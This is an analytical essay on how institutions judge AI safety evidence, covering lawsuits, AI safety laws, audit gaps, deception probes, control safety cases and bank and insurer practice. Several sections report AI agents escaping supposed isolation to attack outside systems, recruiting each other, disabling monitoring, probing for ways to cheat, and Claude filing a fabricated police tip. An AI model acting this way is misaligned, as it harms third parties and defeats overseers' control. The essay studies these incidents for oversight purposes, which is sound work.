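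California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. He also called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

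These are allegations, but they indicate what one institution thinks a developer owes the public. Bonta's case, as reported, rests on what OpenAI could have foreseen, which safeguards it lacked and what it told people, not on a failure to prove that its models were safe. A developer could meet such a standard without a mathematical guarantee. OpenAI's difficulty is that its own record of May and June makes the danger look foreseeable.

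### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October did far less damage, but they arose from work much more like the charity's. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

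In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer.

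Anthropic had evidently relied on the model to recognise that a murder inquiry is an unsuitable place for an example task. Developers hope that training will produce this kind of judgement in situations their rules don't mention, but here it did not. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the disclosure (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company combines training with other defences. The charity would face the same problem, because a rule against sending out bank details doesn't cover what the neighbours gave.

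The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Tip screening, rather than any Anthropic safeguard, had kept it from investigators.

The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent such submissions. Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". Training can only reduce that likelihood. The police statement can be read as asking for more, although "all appropriate steps" describes a duty to take care rather than a guarantee.

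Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This safeguard does not depend on the model's judgement, because an agent with no connection cannot submit a form. Somebody still has to verify that there is no connection, since OpenAI had also believed its agents were cut off.

### What an incident can prove

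A single incident can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The break-in disproved OpenAI's assumption that its agents could not reach the internet or each other. Each incident also proves that the safeguards in place missed at least one failure. The common objection to simulated tests, that the scenario was artificial, has little force when a real company has to shut out the intruders.

Known incidents alone do not establish how often such failures happen. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and The Decoder writes that METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies. Eighty failures would be alarming in a few thousand comparable tasks but very few in a billion, and developers have not published the number of comparable tasks. The number of known incidents also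 depends partly on how hard people have looked.

Anthropic has come closest to supplying the missing figure. Its 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concerns four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

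Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts of other kinds of work. Neither rate measures how often an agent that answers a charity's email would fail.

The Hugging Face numbers are no easier to convert into a failure rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked. Dividing the second number by the first would treat the attackers as independent, but they recruited each other. For an insurer, the attack is closer to one event with about 700 participants than to 700 separate failures. The calculations that use a test record to bound the failure rate do not cover agents that influence one another.

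### Regulating use and consequences

Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc, who study AI at New York University, think incidents like Anthropic's have no obvious fix. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), they argue that requiring hard guarantees from the technology is "practically impossible". They want legislation and company self-monitoring to set expectations for each use of AI and prevent foreseeable harm.

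Dhar and Sedoc draw on their experience with DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the manner of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. DBOT may give different answers if asked twice in a day to value the same company, whereas Damodaran gives the same answer. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc could not eliminate the variation despite considerable effort. New models can also bring unexpected changes, as when one that OpenAI had made less prone to flattery produced more pessimistic output about financial markets.

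Dhar and Sedoc propose that operators and regulators decide how much variation is acceptable for each use. A 7% spread may be acceptable in a valuation, but they would trust a system with a 30% spread much less. Financial applications might have to disclose their expected variation, and an AI companion might need age checks and limits on the relationship. They base this proposal on the finance industry, where fines in the 1990s and later consumer protection laws led firms to set up compliance departments.

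Their case against guarantees is weaker than their case for regulating use. Variation between runs is only one way an AI system can fail. Averaging 50 independent valuations would shrink DBOT's spread from 7% to about 1%, but it would not remove any consistent error, and disclosing the spread would not reveal that error. Random variation was also not the main problem at Hugging Face, where most of the agents on the board did the same wrong thing. The incidents show that the developers' present methods gave no guarantee, but they cannot rule out that another method could, particularly for a narrow rule such as a ban on sending one particular file.

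Rules on use would also have failed to cover these incidents if "use" means what customers do with a product. OpenAI's research model had no customers, and Haiku 4.5 was working on Anthropic's own evaluation when it wrote to the police. Rules on consequences would cover more cases because they apply no matter who was running the agent. Bonta's lawsuit is an attempt to apply such a rule.

### Whether the corrections came in time

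Advocates of empirical alignment can reply that both companies found, disclosed and corrected failures, as the method requires. OpenAI publicly disclosed the warnings it had missed and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. It now monitors its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

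These are substantial corrections, and OpenAI delayed its research to make them. But the method also depends on finding failures quickly, and the companies have a poor record of doing so. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and OpenAI's early July repair worked for about a day. The new safeguards may also be better suited to past failures than to future ones. Anthropic's classifier looks for escapes and unexpected internet access. It would probably have missed the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was working on live web pages as instructed.

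A long delay in noticing a failure can do further harm when the system is still in training. In a run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Training may thus reward a failure while it goes unnoticed, contrary to empirical alignment's assumption that training discourages misbehaviour.

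Companies may also disclose less. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including one from October that its internal agents were able to disable monitoring. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. If companies are sued over incidents they disclose but not over those they keep quiet, voluntary disclosure will be hard to sustain, which is one argument for legally requiring companies to report incidents.

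How quickly the charity notices a fault can matter as much as how often its agent fails. The agent answers about 137 emails a day. If an update caused it to leak once in 1,000 emails, it would leak about 11 times in 81 days. If an alarm caught the first leak and staff stopped the agent within half an hour, it would answer only about three more emails before stopping.

An insurer could test the alarm by planting fake donor records, staging leaks and timing the response. If staff caught all of 30 varied leaks within an hour, the insurer could be fairly confident that they would miss no more than about 10% of similar ones. That takes far less work than the 300,000 leak-free tests needed to establish a leak rate below one in 100,000. However, even a quick response could not recover bank details already sent in the first email.

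## What AI safety laws ask developers to show

The EU and several US states now require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents and to document or publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe. These laws set out in writing what a developer owes the public, so they are a good test of the critics' premise that institutions need more than statistical conclusions. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such texts presuppose evidence that no test of a model's outputs can provide. The four laws examined below require less than that. A harder problem is how outsiders can check what developers say about their own models.

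### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu's May 2026 study covers 21 governance instruments, such as binding laws, voluntary codes and international recommendations. Seventeen are national or international instruments adopted after 2019. The other four serve as comparisons: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, AI companies' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

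For each instrument they asked how much access to a model its evidence presumes ($A$) and how much access outside evaluators routinely get ($V$). They ranked both on a scale of five levels:

- Behavioural: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs.
- Outside-the-box: they also see documents, such as a summary of the training data.
- Grey-box: they see some of the model's internal computations, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
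- White-box: they get the full model and its training data.
- State-embedded: officials inspect the system under legal powers, as in China.

The audit gap is how far $V$ falls below $A$. An instrument is green if $V \geq A$, meaning evaluators can already check what it presumes. It is amber if a controlled access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have at scale.

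Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red, and the UN resolution got no colour. Only Singapore's, which combines a testing toolkit called AI Verify with a questionnaire, was even partly green. Seth and Sankarapu think it does best because it limits its claims to things tests can measure, such as bias or robustness to specified inputs.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Suppose a vendor tells the charity that its agent has no hidden objective because it passed 10,000 tests. The claim is fragile because passing tests is the wrong kind of evidence for it. If the vendor also kept the tests secret, the claim would be fragile for a second reason, because no independent party could repeat them.

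Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows in their inventory against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also report four red rows where the inventory has three, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice.

A more serious problem is that the colours don't follow the stated rule. Eight of the amber instruments accept evidence that anyone can gather by prompting the model. Evaluators can do that, so under the rule these rows should be green. California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act both presume access to test results and documents, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. To justify the red, Seth and Sankarapu start from what they think SB 53 implicitly assumes about catastrophic risk, but they end with a list of claims that "the statute requires", including the absence of hidden objectives.

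The colours therefore reflect how well tests could support claims that Seth and Sankarapu read into the texts. They report that their main finding holds if they recolour the five most debatable amber rows. But that check keeps the assumption that the instruments involve absence claims, so it cannot show whether the laws ask for them.

### Why a clean record cannot prove absence

Their central inference does not depend on the colours. An agent that hides a bad disposition in every test produces the same test record as an agent without one. By Bayes' rule, a record that is equally probable either way does not change a regulator's odds that the agent has the disposition.

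The inference is valid, but it requires the agent to hide its disposition perfectly, because a few hundred clean tests are strong evidence against a disposition that shows in even 1% of them. To do this, the agent would have to recognise every test, including fake donor records that staff had planted in its real inbox. Nobody has shown that current models can do this or that future models won't.

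Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by examining behaviour alone. However, evaluators cannot count the objectives they miss. Planting objectives on purpose, as Hubinger proposes, would let them count the misses as well as the catches.

### Four laws compared

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, but the article sets no maximum failure rate and does not require proof that a model lacks a hidden objective.

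Seth and Sankarapu's own example from the Act is Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but doesn't define how faithful the interpretation must be. A picture highlighting the words that most influenced an answer could technically satisfy this and still tell the overseer little about why the system gave it. Article 14 illustrates a vague standard well, but it concerns explanations of particular outputs rather than hidden objectives.

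California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, according to CalMatters. A California State Assembly analysis calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 has civil penalties, of up to $1 million according to BillTrack50, so Seth and Sankarapu's claim that it dropped the civil penalties in the vetoed SB 1047 is wrong, or at least misleading. A developer can be fined for breaking the disclosure rules, but it does not have to prove to an outside body that its model is safe.

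New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety protocols. Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The final version leaves out the third-party audits that legislators first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

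Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, after Seth and Sankarapu had finished their study. The law requires each large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

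| Law | What the developer must do | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model, document the tests, assess and reduce systemic risks | Not required | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and send risk summaries to the state | Not required | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols | Not required | 72 hours |
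| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and send risk summaries to the state | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours |

None of the four requires a guarantee. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only compliance. If a developer's framework promises 500 tests for deception, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them and reported the results honestly. The developer would have complied even if the model had a hidden objective that all 500 tests missed.

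These laws therefore give little support to the premise that institutions need more than statistical evidence. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this objection by distinguishing what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. They say that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the audit gap remains. They also concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators in other fields often require a documented process when nobody could verify the outcome. They still object that the laws' wording implies more safety than such a process can deliver, which is a fair warning to anyone who takes a published framework as proof that a model is safe.

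All four laws apply to the company that built the charity's agent rather than to the charity. The charity's insurer could read the company's framework to learn which dangers it tests for, but would still have to find out how often the agent leaks donor data.

### Safety cases

Advocates of empirical alignment can use a safety case to connect test results to a claim about safety. A safety case starts with a main claim about a particular system and use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. The charity's main claim might be that its agent is unlikely to do serious harm by disclosing donor data in email. That claim could rest on four smaller ones: the agent leaks donor data in fewer than 0.03% of ordinary emails, a separate program stops it from attaching files from the donor database, staff notice any leak within an hour, and the developer will not replace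 the model without telling the charity.

This format makes the weak points easier to find. The first claim needs 10,000 clean tests that people have properly checked, while the last could rest on a contract clause. The format also shows how doubts add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims and the main claim needs all of them, the chance that they all hold could be as low as 80%.

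Seth and Sankarapu object to a safety case built on behavioural tests only when it depends on an absence claim. They argue that safety cases work in aviation and medicine partly because engineers and doctors know the likely failures fairly well. Another reason they give is that physics or chemistry limits what an aircraft or a drug can do, whereas nothing comparable limits a language model.

A developer can avoid this objection by leaving out the absence claim. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues propose an argument that holds even if the model is misaligned. The charity could assume that its agent wants to leak bank details and ask what would stop it. Removing the agent's access to bank details would work, whereas blocking attachments would still let it type the details into a letter.

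Seth and Sankarapu reply that such a case is about the arrangements around a model, whereas laws often concern the model itself. The four laws weaken that reply, since none of them requires proof of a model's inner properties. A better objection is that the arrangements can fail too. OpenAI's safety precautions for its hacking tests relied on isolation from the internet, and its agents escaped that isolation. A case of this kind needs evidence that the isolation can contain the agents being tested.

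Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that the field is ready for formal audits of safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company can publish good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. If she is right, hiring more auditors will achieve little until companies state their claims more precisely and publish the evidence for them.

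### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look at a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers.

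Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built probes of this kind in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on realistic cases of concealment. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones.

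Suppose a probe works this well on the charity's agent, which writes 50,000 replies a year, five of them deceptive. The probe would flag about 500 honest replies and probably all five deceptive ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged replies would be deceptive, but staff would have to read about 505 replies instead of 50,000.

Internal evidence this accurate could help show that deception is absent. The probe misses at most 5% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, so when it does not flag a reply, the odds that the reply is deceptive fall to about a twentieth of what they were. By contrast, a clean behavioural record left the odds of a hidden disposition unchanged when the agent concealed it perfectly. However, the probe was trained to detect deception in the answer the model is giving. It may miss a disposition that only a later trigger would activate, or forms of deception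 that the labelled examples did not cover.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind contest to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams that could study the model's internals and see the data did much better than a team that could do neither. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the advantage came from looking inside the model. Finding a hidden objective is also easier than showing that a model has none.

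To find out whether outsiders could use such evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme. The developer would state a claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim in three ways:

- A probe would predict from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal.
- Activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different input, would identify the parts of the model that produce refusals.
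- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show that the training had created this internal pattern.

An outside verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on the 0.5-to-1 scale described above, and the computation might be limited to one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier would publish the result whatever it was. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are already feasible on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models above about 405 billion is not yet feasible in secure hardware.

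Seth and Sankarapu require every claim to be one that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as "This model refuses to help with biological weapons." This excludes the claim that motivated the scheme, "this model has no hidden objective," because no set of test cases can decide it. The pilot could still help to establish whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence at all, but a regulator worried about hidden objectives would have to wait for a more ambitious scheme.

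Internal evidence may also be as fragile as behavioural evidence. Models often store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a probe may respond to something other than its target. Seth and Sankarapu cite several disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular method of separating overlapping concepts. In some tests, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. A developer could also train a model to produce the expected probe signal without making the model safer.

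Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. The reply is reasonable, but three kinds of evidence help only if they fail for different reasons. Under the scheme, the verifier would run the developer's own published code for all three, so a mistake in how the developer defines a refusal could affect every result. The charity's AI judges had the same problem when they all missed the same leaks. A verifier who wrote at least one of the analyses independently would be a better check.

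### An outside review with most of the key evidence redacted

Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them. The reports make written arguments, which give reviewers specific claims to reject, as a table of test scores would not. In the report covered by METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In the next report, from February 2026, it argued that models automating AI research posed little risk of a catastrophe. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

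METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. The section on misalignment comes closest to claiming that something is absent, but METR checked it less thoroughly than the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither.

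The other section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers who had only the public version could not have known that the estimates were so close to 2.

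METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of their case relies on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

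In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

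By Seth and Sankarapu's definition, METR's conclusion is fragile for everyone outside the two organisations, because nobody else can repeat the check. METR had far more than behavioural access, but that did not help others verify its conclusion. Redaction could weaken evidence from probes in the same way. The estimate is also about the speed of research, so it is not direct evidence of whether Anthropic's models have hidden objectives.

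Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that keeping commercial secrets from the public does not justify keeping them from a committee that has to judge the risks. He asked for the evidence behind an estimate that METR itself calls highly uncertain, not for a guarantee.

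Evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This goes beyond the routine access Seth and Sankarapu assumed when they measured the audit gap.

But Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and can refuse it. A month earlier, it had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit, though each will hire its own auditor. The public will see only redacted reports, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). But developers must keep the full reports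 for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a later investigation could check the redacted passages.

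## How banks, insurers and safety regulators judge uncertain systems

Banks, insurers, aviation authorities and drug regulators were judging uncertain systems long before anyone drafted a frontier AI law, so their practice is a better test of the premise that institutions need more than statistics. Several of them have now made decisions about AI. An outright refusal supports the premise if the institution refused for lack of proof. Leaving AI outside a particular rule supports it much less, because officials may not have decided yet. Accepting AI on conditions counts against the premise, unless one of the conditions is a guarantee.

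### How banks check their models

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of failing to repay, so the bank expects about 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, 25 would be unremarkable, but 40 would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. A single default can't show whether the model is accurate, so banks and their regulators have had to find ways to judge its predictions across many borrowers.

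Three US regulators revised their joint guidance on model risk in April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes software that merely follows deterministic rules, so the guidance is meant for systems whose answers are uncertain.

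To validate a model, reviewers examine whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. The regulators accept that theory is not always a practical guide, and suggest that for some models it may be better to compare the model with others or use methods that help explain its outputs. Reviewers also compare the model's estimates with what actually happened, as in the defaults example. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps monitoring it to guard against distribution shift, because customers, products and markets change.

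The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. If the charity followed this advice, someone who had not chosen the agent would check it and have the authority to switch it off.

The Federal Reserve and its partners write that even after rigorous validation "material model risk can remain", and they advise banks to use other information alongside a model's output. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validating it, if the bank limits the model's use or watches it more closely. Like the charity, a bank that buys a model may never see the code or the data behind it. The regulators still want the bank to understand the model as well as it can and to compare its results with real outcomes.

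SR 26-2 is advice, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not officially criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is good evidence of what regulators consider sound practice, but weaker evidence of what they would force a bank to do.

### Generative AI and the OCC's framework

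A footnote in SR 26-2 leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators do not tell banks to stop using these models, but leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. Critics could take the exclusion as an admission that a language model cannot pass validation, though the regulators do not give that as a reason. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the change, adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must meanwhile sort out agentic AI for themselves.

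In practice, the old method also fits language models badly because some of their output can't be checked against a later outcome. A bank can check a credit model's estimate when the borrower eventually repays or defaults, but a thank-you letter has no such outcome. The charity could apply the method to leaks, which either happen or don't, but only if someone notices them.

On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is a term from a recent executive order. It covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots, and does not imply that a system is cleverer than people. The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

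The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Replacing a language model with deterministic software would not by itself satisfy an examiner who took this view.

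Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the records a bank may keep. Before deploying an agent, and after any material change, the bank may record what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. An inventory may link these limits to a named owner and monitoring arrangements. The charity could write such a record for its agent in an afternoon.

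The amount, rigour and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test whether it can detect and contain a failure, suspend the agent and recover.

For assurance, the OCC looks for evidence that the controls around a system keep working. It does not set a maximum failure rate or ask for proof that a model lacks a hidden objective. The OCC has accepted generative AI on conditions, but according to Morrison Foerster, its framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements, which is why almost everything in it is something a bank "may" do.

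Supervisors may ask harder questions in private. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. A recovery plan is useful only if something fails, so supervisors who ask for one are not relying on a guarantee against failure.

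### What insurers are excluding

Insurers have been less willing to cover AI risks. On April 23, 2026, the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The figure appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Approval allows an insurer to sell policies with the exclusion, but does not mean that the commissioner has found AI unsafe.

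Many of the requests concern three standard exclusions written by ISO, a company that drafts policy wording for US insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes each one. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when generative AI caused them. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

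These exclusions are optional. Joe Lam, who helped to write them, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. He argued that insurers who cannot exclude a new risk might refuse to insure a customer at all, so an exclusion can keep the rest of the policy available. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI but told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion for now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. W.R. Berkley went furthest, barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI in several kinds of professional and management cover.

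The charity may be better insured than these headlines suggest. In an October 2025 analysis reproduced by CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. But separate cyber policies still offered cover for privacy and security breaches involving AI, and a leaked donor list is such a breach. The charity should still check how its policy defines a "user". If it means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

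Many existing insurance policies cover AI only because their drafters didn't think to mention it. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (a specialist insurer) and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such coverage, which insurers had not priced. An insurer that now excludes AI may be doing so more to correct this oversight than because it has judged the technology too risky.

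### Opacity and correlated losses

Insurers give two main reasons for caution, and a better test record would only partly answer either of them.

Some insurers object that AI systems are opaque. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software with AI in it, told the Financial Times that language models were too unpredictable to insure, calling them "a black box". This is the closest any of these institutions comes to the critics' argument. Other insurers complain that they can't see how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collect little data on this use. An insurer could ask the charity whether it had connected the model to the donor database, but could not learn this from a proof about the model.

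The Geneva Association also applied a standard test of insurability, which the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Its nine criteria include whether losses occur at random, how large the biggest and the average loss might be, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Generative AI failed three criteria, was under strain on five and passed one. CSIS lists the maximum possible loss and the customer's superior knowledge among the failures, but names the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.

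None of the nine criteria is a guarantee. Berliner's test even requires some randomness, because nobody needs insurance against a loss that cannot happen.

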